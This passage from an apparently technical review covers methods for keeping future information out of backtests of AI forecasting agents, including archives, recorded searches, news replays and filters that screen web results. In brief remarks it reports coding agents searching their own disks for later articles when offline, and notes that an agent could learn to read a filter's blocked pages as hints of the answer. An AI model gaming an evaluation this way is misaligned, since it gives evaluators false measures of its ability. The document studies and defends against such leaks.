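The number of leaks the check caught depended on the days from which it altered the data. Wang planted four kinds of leak in four runs from each of the three periods, 48 cases in all. At first, the check altered the data from three fixed points in each period. It missed 12 cases, all in 2026, when none of the three points fell on a day when the agent made a decision. The missed leaks included headlines matched by calendar date and the next day's return. With these leaks, altering the data changes the prompt for a decision only if the alteration starts right after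 that decision. With the points moved to decision days, the check caught all 48 cases and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered program. Wang knew about these leaks, so the result doesn't guarantee that the check would catch an unfamiliar one.

### Proving that no leak exists

Fonseca also describes a program that inspects a backtest's calculations without running them. It gives every computed value the latest availability date among its inputs. A mean of values from Monday to Friday therefore becomes available on Friday, and the program rejects any Wednesday decision that uses it. The program still rejects the decision if the mean is relabelled as Wednesday's data, because it tracks the original dates.

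This method caught all 33 planted leaks, and Fonseca proves that any backtest it accepts is free of lookahead. However, the method also rejected 15 of 20 harmless programs, including some that subtract a later value from itself, because it doesn't examine what each calculation does with its inputs. The proof assumes that the availability dates are correct and that the backtest is written in Fonseca's notation. If programs may calculate an item's availability date from other data, no method can decide for every program whether it is free of lookahead. That problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is known to be unsolvable.

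Neither method tests the model's memory. Altering the later prices in a database doesn't change the model's weights, so an agent that remembers Kodak's rise would buy the stock before the rise in both runs and pass. Testing memory in the same way would require altering the later text in the training data and retraining the model.

On the open web, the evaluator can't construct the second version of the data, because that would require a publication date for every fact and a search ranking rebuilt as if later events had gone differently. An evaluator can insert an altered page into the search results and see whether the agent's answer changes, but this tests only that page. Fonseca's method rejects any agent whose searches have no date limit, and accepts a search only if it reads a store in which every item has an availability date. To test a web-browsing agent this way, an evaluator first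 needs a collection of pages saved at known times.

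## Evidence recorded before the outcome is known

In a live evaluation, the agent forecasts events that haven't happened yet, such as the result of an upcoming match, so it can't look up the answer. The evaluator records each forecast while the question is open and scores it after the event. The agent can search the web without restriction, because all the pages, search rankings and training data date from before the outcome. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff or check when pages were published.

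Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four language models forecast all 104 matches before kick-off and compared their forecasts with a bookmaker's. Models released after the tournament can't be added to that comparison, and the next World Cup is in 2030.

### Live tournaments and what they cost

Several live evaluations run continuously. ForecastBench collects forecasts on hundreds of open questions. FutureX releases new questions every week, and Tao and colleagues report 80 for 16–22 September 2026. Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and can give every model the same collected evidence, so differences in score come from the models rather than their search results.

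Metaculus runs live tournaments under the name FutureEval, mostly for bots. Its peer score compares each forecast with those of everyone else who answered the same question. FutureSearch, which enters these tournaments, publishes the standings:

| Live evaluation | Leader | FutureSearch's agent |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval bot tournament, summer 2026 (284 entries) | laertes, 5,803 | 2nd, 5,784 |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 (bots and people) | laertes, 1,099 | 1,022, ahead of the third-placed human |
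| ForecastBench tournament (506 entries) | model-4, 69.5 | 19th, 67.6 |

A bot, laertes, beat every human in the Metaculus Cup. Anyone can enter that contest, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier matches between bots and Metaculus's team of professionals.

The main drawback of this reliability is delay. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". A developer who changes an agent's prompt today must wait a few months for results on a few hundred questions to find out whether the change helped. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have all changed, and the developer cannot rerun last quarter with the old prompt.

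The company's record in MiniBench, a Metaculus contest that starts a new round every two weeks, shows how hard live results are to interpret. Its agent came first of 203 in the round that began on 7 September 2026, then fifth of 234, seventh of 304 and seventeenth of 407. Nobody could tell from these placings alone whether the agent got worse, the competition got better or the questions suited it less.

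Live results are also hard to diagnose. If each agent does its own research, a good score may come from finding better evidence or from interpreting it better. A reviewer who examines a failed forecast months later knows the outcome, and may blame the agent for missing a clue that nobody would have noticed at the time. To judge the forecast fairly, the reviewer needs to see what the agent could have found when it made the forecast, but the web no longer shows it.

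### Saving the pages and asking later

An evaluator can avoid most of these costs by saving the evidence while the question is open and having agents forecast from it later. FutureSearch does it in four steps:

1. On the as-of date, research agents search the live web for anything related to the question. They typically find 10,000 to 20,000 pages, mostly news but also datasets, government filings and analysts' reports.
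2. The company stores the text of those pages in a database.
3. After the event, a forecasting agent gets the question and a search tool that returns only stored pages. It has no internet access.
4. The evaluator scores the forecast immediately, because the outcome is already known.

FutureSearch calls this pastcasting. It relies on capture time, since anything in the database was public when the crawler fetched it.

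*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark of this kind, BTF. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor, BTF-2, which keeps 1,417 of an original 1,499 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by December. Each question has an average of about 10,100 stored pages, ranging from 6,000 to 19,000. The original 1,499 questions have about 16.2 million documents in total, but only 8.7 million are unique because related questions share pages.

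Some of the questions they dropped had answers that were knowable before the question was asked, or had writing, crawling and resolution dates that didn't match. Dates need care even in the questions they kept. One was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a new national strike of at least a week between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The agent's research included news from 21 October, six days into that period. This is not a leak if the evaluator treats the time of the crawl as the as-of date. But if the lecturers had declared the strike on 17 October, the answer would have been in the database.

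### A search engine for stored pages

An agent can't read 10,000 pages for every question, so it needs a search engine that works on the stored copies. FutureSearch built one called RetroSearch, and its evaluations page explains how it handles a query:

1. It sends the query to Serper and gets Google's results for today.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and other archives.
3. It removes every page for which it has no stored copy.
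4. A small language model writes a new snippet for each remaining page from the stored text.
5. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format.

Stored copies and rewritten snippets keep out later text, but step 1 still uses Google's current ranking to determine which stored pages the agent sees and in what order. The ranking could therefore leak future information, as described earlier, even though every page is old. FutureSearch itself lists the choice of results among the ways a date-limited Google search leaks, and Tao and colleagues make the same criticism of BTF.

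Today's search results for a finished event may also be mostly reports of its outcome. RetroSearch discards those, which may leave the agent with fewer results than it would have got at the time. This error makes the agent look worse, the opposite of the effect of ranking leakage.

Available comparisons suggest that the combined effect is small, at least while an archive is new. Wildman and colleagues report that pastcasting gave results comparable to forecasts with the live internet on questions that were still open. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Deep Research Bench* that agents using RetroSearch did about as well as agents on the live web across 89 research tasks. But when an archive is only a few months old, Google's ranking has had little time to change, so these comparisons may not hold for older archives.

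Agents on BTF-2 forecast more accurately than earlier agents had with the live web, and Liptay and colleagues also take this as support for the method. This evidence is weaker, because the later agents ran on newer models and leakage would also have raised their scores.

### What an evaluator can learn from a rerun

Because the archive stays the same, an evaluator can change one part of an agent and rerun every question. On BTF-2, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of four. To find out whether its advantage came from better research or better judgment of the evidence, Liptay and colleagues gave all four models the same prepared research summaries and no search tool.

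| Brier score | Agent does its own research | Model gets prepared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus lost its lead when it could not search, so its advantage came largely from finding information that the summaries lacked. Gemini and Grok each did about as well without search as with it. A live leaderboard would have shown only the scores with search.

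Stored evidence also helps with the problem of hindsight. One question asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. The Opus agent gave 30%, because the house had scheduled the vote repeatedly without holding it. A stronger agent, which FutureSearch built by combining several methods, gave 70% from the same archive. It had noticed that Brazil would host the COP30 climate summit in November and would want something to show for it. The Opus agent had made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned the summit. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. A reviewer can fairly call this a mistake, because another agent found the clue without knowing the outcome. (The stronger agent's overall lead, 0.119 against 0.130, is less certain. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted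 it too closely to these questions.)

The other advantage is the number of questions. The third edition, BTF-3, had 1,907 when Epoch AI described it, and 2,386 on FutureSearch's current leaderboard. FutureSearch says that a change made on Monday can have 1,907 scored forecasts within hours, for about $2,000. In one comparison on 1,810 of the questions, its own system beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.010, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions:

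- On 300 questions, a typical live season, it would be about ±0.003 × √(1810/300) = ±0.007.
- On 100 questions, it would be about ±0.013, and the same lead could easily be chance.

The drawback of this speed is that a developer who tests dozens of versions on one archive will eventually pick one that scored well by luck, as with the 20 versions of a forecasting agent in the section on finance. FutureSearch acknowledges the risk and treats live tournaments as the final test. Its agent ranks first on its own benchmark, second in the FutureEval tournament and nineteenth on ForecastBench. The competitors and questions differ, so the differences in rank don't prove overfitting, but the live results deserve more weight.

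### Recording what each search engine returned

Unlike BTF, ForecastGym saves the search results as well as the pages. This is the benchmark by Tao and colleagues in which searches run after settlement leaked many outcomes. Its yes-or-no questions come from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and close within 14 days. Every two days until the event, a program sends queries about each question to four search services (Serper, Tavily, Exa and Parallel) and stores everything they return.

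A language model plans up to four queries for each collection. They cover the source that will settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. If one service's results leave a gap, the model can send that service two more queries. When a collection fails, the team marks it as missed and doesn't try to reconstruct it afterwards.

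Tao and colleagues express the difference from a date filter in two formulas. Let t be the as-of date and T the later day on which an evaluator runs a backtest. W(t) is everything on the web up to time t, and S(Q, W) is what a search service returns when it runs the queries Q on the web W. An evaluator who searches afterwards with a date filter gets

E_filtered = {d ∈ S(Q, W(T)) : date(d) ≤ t}

This is the set of documents d that the service finds on the web of day T and assigns a date no later than t. The condition checks only the date, which may be wrong or missing, and the text is the version in W(T). If a publisher later replaces a match preview with the final score but the page keeps its early date, it still passes the filter. A page with no date is excluded, even if it was public at t. The service also selects and ranks the documents using data it has collected up to day T.

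An evaluator who searches at time t with service k, and saves the results, gets

E_captured = Sₖ(Q, W(t)) ⊆ W(t)

The symbol ⊆ means that W(t) contains everything on the left. This holds because the service had only W(t) to search, and the formula doesn't use date(d), which could be wrong. For example, a service might return a page on 20 September that is dated 27 September because it previews a match on that day. The page was public on 20 September, since the program downloaded it then. The ranking is valid for the same reason.

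During the replay, the program withholds some valid documents because they could give the agent a shortcut. It hides pages that show the question's own market price, which the agent could copy, and pages with a printed date later than the replay date. The second rule discards some evidence that the formula would allow.

### Results from the first recording

The first batch opened on 14 September 2026. Tao and colleagues selected 150 questions from 6,754 candidate markets, avoiding those whose outcome was already nearly certain according to the market. Two weeks of recording produced 131,000 search results, and the requests cost about $130. By the time of their analysis, 144 questions had settled.

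All four models tested were released before the batch opened. The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast before each event, using the results recorded from Tavily.

| Forecaster | No evidence | Recorded evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market price | – | 0.176 |

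Without evidence, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Every model improved when given evidence, but all of them still did worse than the market. Averaging the four models' forecasts didn't match the market's performance, and neither did averaging them with the market price.

Next, the researchers kept Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model and changed the search service.

| Evidence from | Gemini's Brier score |
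|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.212 |
| Exa | 0.213 |
| Tavily | 0.218 |
| Serper | 0.255 |

In this batch, the choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. The best and worst services differ by 0.043, and the best and worst models by 0.027. But most of each gap comes from a single outlier. Without Serper, the services differ by 0.006, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models differ by 0.003. The models were also fairly similar in strength, so a wider selection might have reversed the comparison.

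The models saw only the text that each search service sent and could not open a page to read the rest. Tavily and Parallel are built for AI agents and send page content or long excerpts, while Serper passes on Google's results. Serper's poor score therefore does not mean that Google searches badly, and an agent that could open pages might do much better with it. A benchmark should use the same search service throughout, or at least report which one it used. The four services overlapped very little, and about four in five of the pages came from only one of them.

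To find out why the models trailed the market, the researchers gave Gemini the outcomes and had it examine the forecasts that were furthest behind. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales. Traders put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, presumably because they followed sales data that no search returned. The album sold 61,000. Misreading affected a question about whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 transits in a week, when the rules allowed at most 226. Every model read the rule, yet three of them put the probability between 43% and 60%, while traders put it at 6%.

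A model given the outcome will rate some facts as more informative than they seemed at the time, so its split between missing and misread information is only a rough guide. The sample is also narrow, since 109 of the 150 questions concern sport and culture. The models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets, and almost all of the gap between the models and the market came from other questions.

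### Replaying the news day by day

Each BTF question has one as-of date. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation in which the as-of date advances, to test whether agents update their forecasts as news arrives. It runs from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026, and 330 questions resolve during that period. The agent has two special commands, one to submit a forecast and one to move to the next day.

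The evidence comes from Common Crawl News, a public archive of news articles saved as they appeared. The agent starts with 7.12 million articles from 141 sources, and another 244,000 arrive during the simulation. Goel and colleagues used this archive instead of a commercial search service because they had found faults in Brave Search's date filter.

Agents can also use a shell, which lets them run programs and search files. A shell is useful for research but risky in a backtest, because articles from after the simulated date may be on the same disk. The coding agents in Gui's study searched their machines this way when they had no network. Goel and colleagues therefore let an agent read only its own files and the article folders up to the simulated date, and give it no web search or commands that download pages.

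The questions have no fixed list of answers. For each one, the agent names up to five possible outcomes and gives each a probability p(o). The score is

Brier skill score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − c(o))²

where c(o) is 1 for the correct outcome and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct outcome even if the agent didn't name it. Certainty about the right answer scores 1, no forecast scores 0, and certainty about a wrong answer scores −1. An agent that gives 60% to the right answer and 30% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09) = 0.75.

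GPT-5.5 did best, with its favoured answer correct on about 25% of the questions. Several open-weight models (those that anyone can download) had negative scores, so they would have done better by not forecasting. The researchers then varied the conditions for GPT-5.5:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Day-by-day replay | 24.8% |
| Same, but no new articles after the first day | 17.9% |
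| Each question asked separately, the day before it resolves | 31.2% |

New articles clearly helped the agent. But it did better when it started each question from scratch just before the deadline than when it had followed the news for weeks, so it was not making full use of what it had read.

Sealing the evidence doesn't remove hindsight from the questions. A language model wrote them from Al Jazeera articles published during the simulated period, and the section on forecasting questions described the weaknesses of this method. The agent can also see every question from the first day, so if one concerns an election that nobody had called by December, the agent learns that an election is coming.

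### Reddit as the archive, and when search made forecasts worse

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used an archive that someone else had already saved. It holds monthly copies of 20 Reddit forums from January 2024 to January 2026, with about 221,000 posts and 18.1 million comments, each marked with its exact creation time. The as-of date, `t0`, is normally the day before a Polymarket question closes. The database applies the condition `created_at < t0` to every request, much like the query for Alder's earnings.

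The filter Ye and colleagues used may let in a little later information. They kept only items with a voting score of at least 5, and posts with at least three comments. A new post has neither, so the counts must come from some later time. For posts written just before t0, some of the votes may reflect events after t0.

The team tested nine open-weight models on 216 questions, with and without the archive. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, with its score falling by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. The score of the ninth, a small reasoning model, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long chains of thought left too little room for the evidence.

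The averages hide large differences between topics. For eight of the models, the researchers counted the wrong predictions that the archive corrected and subtracted the right ones that it turned wrong. The result was +16 for sport and +12 for awards, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts in advance, but −31 for entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment questions asked whether a song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week, and the answer was nearly always no. Models without search predicted on the basis that most songs never reach number one, and were usually right. Search turned up posts by enthusiastic fans, which the models treated as evidence that the song would top the chart.

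A model's Brier score can also improve while its decisions get worse. With the archive, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 64 wrong predictions but got 91 wrong that it had previously gotten right. Its Brier score still improved from 0.250 to 0.230, because its wrong forecasts moved closer to 50%, where the score penalizes them less.

These results depend on how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. An automated check, which knew each outcome, searched Reddit for evidence on both sides and labelled each item it found. It scored each side as

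2 × (strong items) + (weak items) − (items against)

and then judged how well the archive supported the side that won. The researchers kept only questions with strong support, and balanced them by outcome and topic. As mentioned earlier, this selection favours any agent that believes Reddit. Suppose Reddit leans clearly one way on 100 questions and is right on 70. If the check works perfectly, it keeps those 70 and drops the 30 on which Reddit was wrong. An agent that always follows Reddit then scores 100% instead of 70%.

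Ye and colleagues chose questions this way because a question that Reddit never discussed can't test an agent's use of Reddit. They could have met that requirement by selecting questions by the amount of discussion, whichever side it favoured. Their selection probably inflated the benefit they measured. The harm they found is more convincing, because it appeared even though the selection made harm harder to find.

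### Archives go out of date

Saved pages keep later information from reaching an agent through its tools, but a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. Before their paper on BTF-2 came out in April 2026, Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. One of the best models available was therefore already too recent for the benchmark.

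BTF-3 has as-of dates in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May. Before listing its score of 0.120, the best of any single model, FutureSearch looked for signs that it knew the answers:

- Asked to choose among possible results of five events in May, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, it got all five wrong.
- Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff than on those that resolved six weeks later.
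- It made fewer nearly certain forecasts than most of the other models.
- In its biggest wins, every important source predated the as-of date.

The comparison of leads is the most informative check because it uses the benchmark's own questions. The quiz covered only five events, four of them in sport and entertainment. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes, but it can't rule out a subtler advantage. A model that knows the news of spring 2026 can search more precisely than the oldest model on the leaderboard, whose training ended in June 2025, and this may explain part of the difference between their scores.

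Tao and colleagues apply a stricter rule and rank a model only on batches that opened after its release. They left GPT-6.1 Sol out of the ranking because it came out after their questions had settled, even though its score without evidence (0.266) gave no sign that it knew the outcomes. Under this rule, every new model needs a new batch, and the evaluator has to wait for outcomes again. Developers can still use a completed batch to test any number of changes to agents built on models released before it opened.

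Ye and colleagues suggest that their benchmark avoids the problem because new markets keep resolving. But their Reddit archive ends on 31 January 2026, so unless they add later months, agents will have to forecast new markets from increasingly old evidence. For half of the existing questions, the as-of date was already at least 23 days before the market closed.

### Leads that nobody saved

An agent that asks a question nobody anticipated will find nothing in the archive. In ForecastGym, a language model writes the queries during the recording, before any forecaster sees them, so the benchmark can't reward an agent for thinking of a better search. FutureSim has no social media, and Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 lagged behind the market on Nepal's next prime minister partly for that reason. BTF's larger stores give an agent more freedom, but BTF's research agents still decided which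 pages to save. An agent that searches as they did may have an advantage over one that searches differently.

This effect is hard to measure using only an archive. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether a crucial page was missing, the question was too hard, or something unlikely had happened. Outsiders can't easily investigate either, because they have to ask FutureSearch for access to RetroSearch.

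Missing pages usually make an agent look worse than it would in real use, while a leaked outcome makes it look better. Missing pages are therefore the safer error for an evaluator who wants to avoid overstating an agent's ability. They can still distort a comparison, because they most affect the agents that research most widely. Wang and colleagues try to give agents more of the web by combining an offline archive with live searches, and they remove any search results later than the as-of date.

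## Today's web with later information screened out

Screened web search lets an agent run any query on today's web, and a language model checks each result for information from after the question's date before the agent reads it. If the check worked perfectly, an evaluator could ask questions as of any past date without having saved anything beforehand.

Ideally, the check would keep a page only if its current text was already public at t0. It is usually impossible to tell this from a live page, so the checking model looks for signs of later information instead. Evaluators disagree about whether the model should know the answer to the question.

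### A filter that knows the answer

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* describes a filter between an agent and its two tools, a search engine and a page reader. For every search result or page, the filter receives the question, the as-of date and the true answer. It removes an item for either of two reasons:

- The item states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date.
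- The item carries a date after t0 in its address, publication details or text, whatever its content.

One test question asked for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. A date filter can let through Yahoo's page of past prices because its address is old, even though its table grows every trading day. With unrestricted web access, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter on, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

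The researchers ran five models on 61 resolved questions from FutureX, three times each. Scores run from 0 to 100, and harder questions count for more.

| Model | Unrestricted web | Filtered web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 | −36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 | −34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 | −33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 | −31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8 | 22.8 | −25.0 |

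The unrestricted agents had no date limit, so these differences don't show how much the filter adds to an ordinary date filter. The filtered web still helped the models, which scored 13 to 25 points higher with it than without tools.

The researchers also compared filtered scores with FutureX's live leaderboard for one week in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92 across 11 runs. This is weaker evidence than 11 independent runs would be, because the runs come from only five methods and repeated runs of a method share one live score. Averaging the runs of each method gives a correlation of about 0.89, and much of that comes from Kimi-K2.5, which was worst on both tests. Among the other four methods, all based on GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.58, and the method that came second on the filtered web came last on the live leaderboard. Even a backtest that ranks methods correctly may score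 all of them too high or too low.

### Why the lost points are not all leakage

The filter lowers scores by removing leaks, but also by removing evidence that a forecaster could have read at the time. To measure how often it missed leaks and how often it blocked legitimate material, the researchers labelled 150 samples from each tool without looking at the filter's decisions. The filter caught 24 of 26 leaks in the search results and all 41 leaks on full pages, but 14 of the 55 pages it blocked were legitimate.

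One of its mistakes concerned whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published an article with its final predictions, which included *Bugonia*. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer. If the Academy had not nominated *Bugonia*, the same article would have implied a wrong answer, and that reason for blocking it would not have applied.

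Suppose ten commentators publish predictions before a vote on a bill. Six expect it to pass and four expect it to fail, so an agent that simply counts them would forecast a 60% chance of passage. The filter would distort that forecast if it removed most of the predictions that turned out to be right.

| Outcome | Predictions left (pass / fail) | Agent's forecast | Brier score with filter | Brier score without filter |
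|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 2 / 4 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| The bill fails | 6 / 1 | 86% | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The agent does worse whichever way the vote goes, because the filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones. The articles and the as-of date are the same in both rows, but the agent's forecast depends on the outcome. This backtest therefore has lookahead by Fonseca's definition, even though every article the agent reads is old.

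An agent could also exploit such a filter. In the example, it would do well by betting against the evidence it sees. Agentic Time Machine returns an "access restricted" message when it blocks a page, so an agent tuned on many such backtests might learn to treat a blocked prediction as a correct one.

The researchers would rather block a page wrongly than miss a leak. They argue that a wrongly blocked page usually leads only to some extra searching, because other pages carry the same information. The agent in the *Bugonia* case did find similar predictions elsewhere. After a missed leak, the agent no longer needs to do the research. When a question asked which film would top a box-office chart on 19 March 2026, the filter passed a search result dated 2019 whose text named *Hoppers* as the leader for 13–15 March, so the agent only had to copy the title.

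This defence is reasonable for a question with plenty of coverage but weaker when few people have written about the subject. The filter also applies the same rule to every substitute page. It can block the right figure and let a wrong one through. For a question about the Nikkei share index, it blocked the pages with the correct closing value but let through an undated LinkedIn post quoting another day's close, which the agent gave as its answer.

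### A reviewer that sees neither question nor answer

Wang and colleagues designed FABench, their benchmark of 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, to avoid this dependence on the outcome. Its web search works in five steps:

1. A program sends the agent's query to Google with a date filter, which only narrows the candidates.
2. The program fetches each page and removes menus and advertisements. It replaces a Wikipedia article with the last revision from before t0, which needs no review.
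3. A reviewer, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, receives the page's text, address, title and date, together with t0. It removes leftovers such as lists of recommended articles and judges whether the remaining text was public before t0. It may run two searches and read three other pages to settle a doubtful date.
4. If the text contains later information, or its timing stays unclear, the program withholds the whole page.
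5. For a page that passes, the agent gets an excerpt copied from the reviewed text. It never sees Google's own titles, snippets or dates, because Google generates them today.

The reviewer's instructions allow forecasts and plans published before t0, so the *Variety* article would pass. The undated LinkedIn post should fail unless the reviewer could establish its date. Agents get the same error message whether a page is withheld, blocked or offline, so they can't tell from the message why the page is unavailable.

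Agents can search both the web and an archive of about 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl captured between September 2025 and t0, plus 684 Wikipedia revisions. Up to half of each list of results comes from the web and the rest from the archive. The archive's ranking formula uses only word counts from these old documents, which prevents ranking leakage. The web candidates still come from today's Google ranking, so ranking leakage remains possible there.

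Wang and colleagues say the way the archive was built prevents leaks. That is convincing for the news pages, which Common Crawl collected independently of the questions. The Wikipedia articles may be an exception, because the team chose them based on the people and topics named in each question and its sources. If a source named the eventual winner of a prize, the presence of that person's article could be a faint hint.

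In the runs that used only screened web search, the reviewer completed 302,561 reviews, counting a page each time a search returned it, and withheld 16.0% of the pages for disclosing later information. To test its consistency, the reviewer judged 3,087 pages at both low and high reasoning effort. The decisions agreed for 95.7% of these pages, and only 14 pages passed at low effort but were judged to disclose later information at high effort. This shows that the reviewer is consistent, but gives little information about leaks that it misses at both settings. All the reviews in the study cost about $1,200.

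### Wider coverage or leftover leaks?

Eight models answered the questions under four kinds of access. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), converted back from the rescaled score that Wang and colleagues report.

| Model | No tools | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.176 |
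| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.196 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.204 | 0.201 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

With the archive alone, models improved about four fifths as much as they did with both sources, so leaks on the live web can't explain most of the benefit of searching.

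Every model did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive, by about 0.007 on average. The difference is statistically significant for the eight models together, but GPT-6 Sol is the only model with a significant difference of its own. The screened web may have done better because it has useful old pages that the archive lacks, or because some later information got past the reviewer.

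Web search helped most in technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on the site of a company or regulator and may never appear in the news. This fits the explanation that the web helps because it covers more sources. But companies also update such pages when an event happens, so the gains could instead come from later information that the screening missed. For example, the web consistently helped on the question of whether the model Kimi K3 would come out by the end of July, which a single overlooked update could have answered. The most direct way to choose between the two explanations would be to read the pages that agents used on such questions.

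Wang and colleagues argue that leakage can account for at most the web's small lead over the archive. That holds only if the screened web, without leaks, would be at least as informative as the archive. If it lacked some useful news, or the reviewer withheld too much, leaks could have offset that loss and also produced the lead. Comparing agents that have only the archive with agents that have both sources avoids some of this difficulty, because the second group can still use the archive. Averaged over the models, the gain from adding the web was too small to distinguish from zero.

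More pages can also mislead models. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September, which it did not. With the archive, every model put the probability at 0.40 or less. With the screened web, four models put it between 0.50 and 0.75. Two of these cited a possible launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to late 2026 or beyond.

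The gain from searching also varies between sets of questions. In an earlier trial, the team gave three models 232 questions as of 1 March, with an older version of the tools and at most 20 tool calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash forecast slightly worse with either source than with none, while the other two changed little. All three again did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive.

For 54 of the main benchmark's questions, Wang and colleagues had a Polymarket price from just before t0. They compared forecasts on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Without tools, every model scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 above it, and three of them beat it.

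In ForecastGym, by contrast, all four models trailed the market when they used search results recorded before the outcome. Leftover leaks might explain part of the difference, but the markets also differ. Of the 33 questions that FABench took directly from Polymarket, half came from markets with less than about $10,400 in total trading, and prices in such small markets may be easier to match. FABench also included some questions that could qualify only if the answer was yes, which favours an agent that leans towards yes. Moreover, 54 questions are too few to show whether a lead of two or three points is real.

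### What gets past a blind filter

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also hides the question and answer from its filter, but uses a stricter rule. The filter drops any search result that mentions an event after the cutoff, even if the event is only scheduled or speculated about, and drops doubtful cases too. It would drop a preview of an election due the week after the cutoff, which FABench's reviewer would let through.

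A test of the filter's effect had four models answer 300 questions from FutureX's archive three times in each of three conditions. Both search conditions used the same stored search results, so changes to the web could not affect the comparison. Scores are again out of 100, and random guessing scores about 34.

| Model | No search | Date filter and content filter | Date filter only | Results the content filter kept |
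|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 42.6% |

Adding the content filter lowered the models' scores by 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the study's main test, the best of 27 model configurations scored only 11.0 points higher than the worst. A reader therefore can't learn much from comparing two evaluators' scores without knowing how each screened the web.

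Ma and colleagues point out that this fall, too, reflects more than leakage. Their filter discarded nearly 60% of the results, including schedules and predictions that any forecaster could have read at the time. It also made plain mistakes, such as removing a September 2025 page as too recent for a question about the Hugo Awards with an April 2026 cutoff.

They then had GPT 6.1 Sol examine 10,000 results that had passed the filter. It flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as leaks, and human reviewers confirmed all 137. The reviewers also checked a sample of 1,000 results that the model had marked as clean and found no leaks. This is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.3% among the results marked clean, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.7%.

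The audit defined leakage more narrowly than the filter did. It counted a result only if it stated a fact about something that had happened after the cutoff. It allowed schedules and predictions, which is sensible because they can be part of the information set. But this means the 1.37% is not the filter's failure rate under its own rule. The audit also did not measure hints from today's search ranking.

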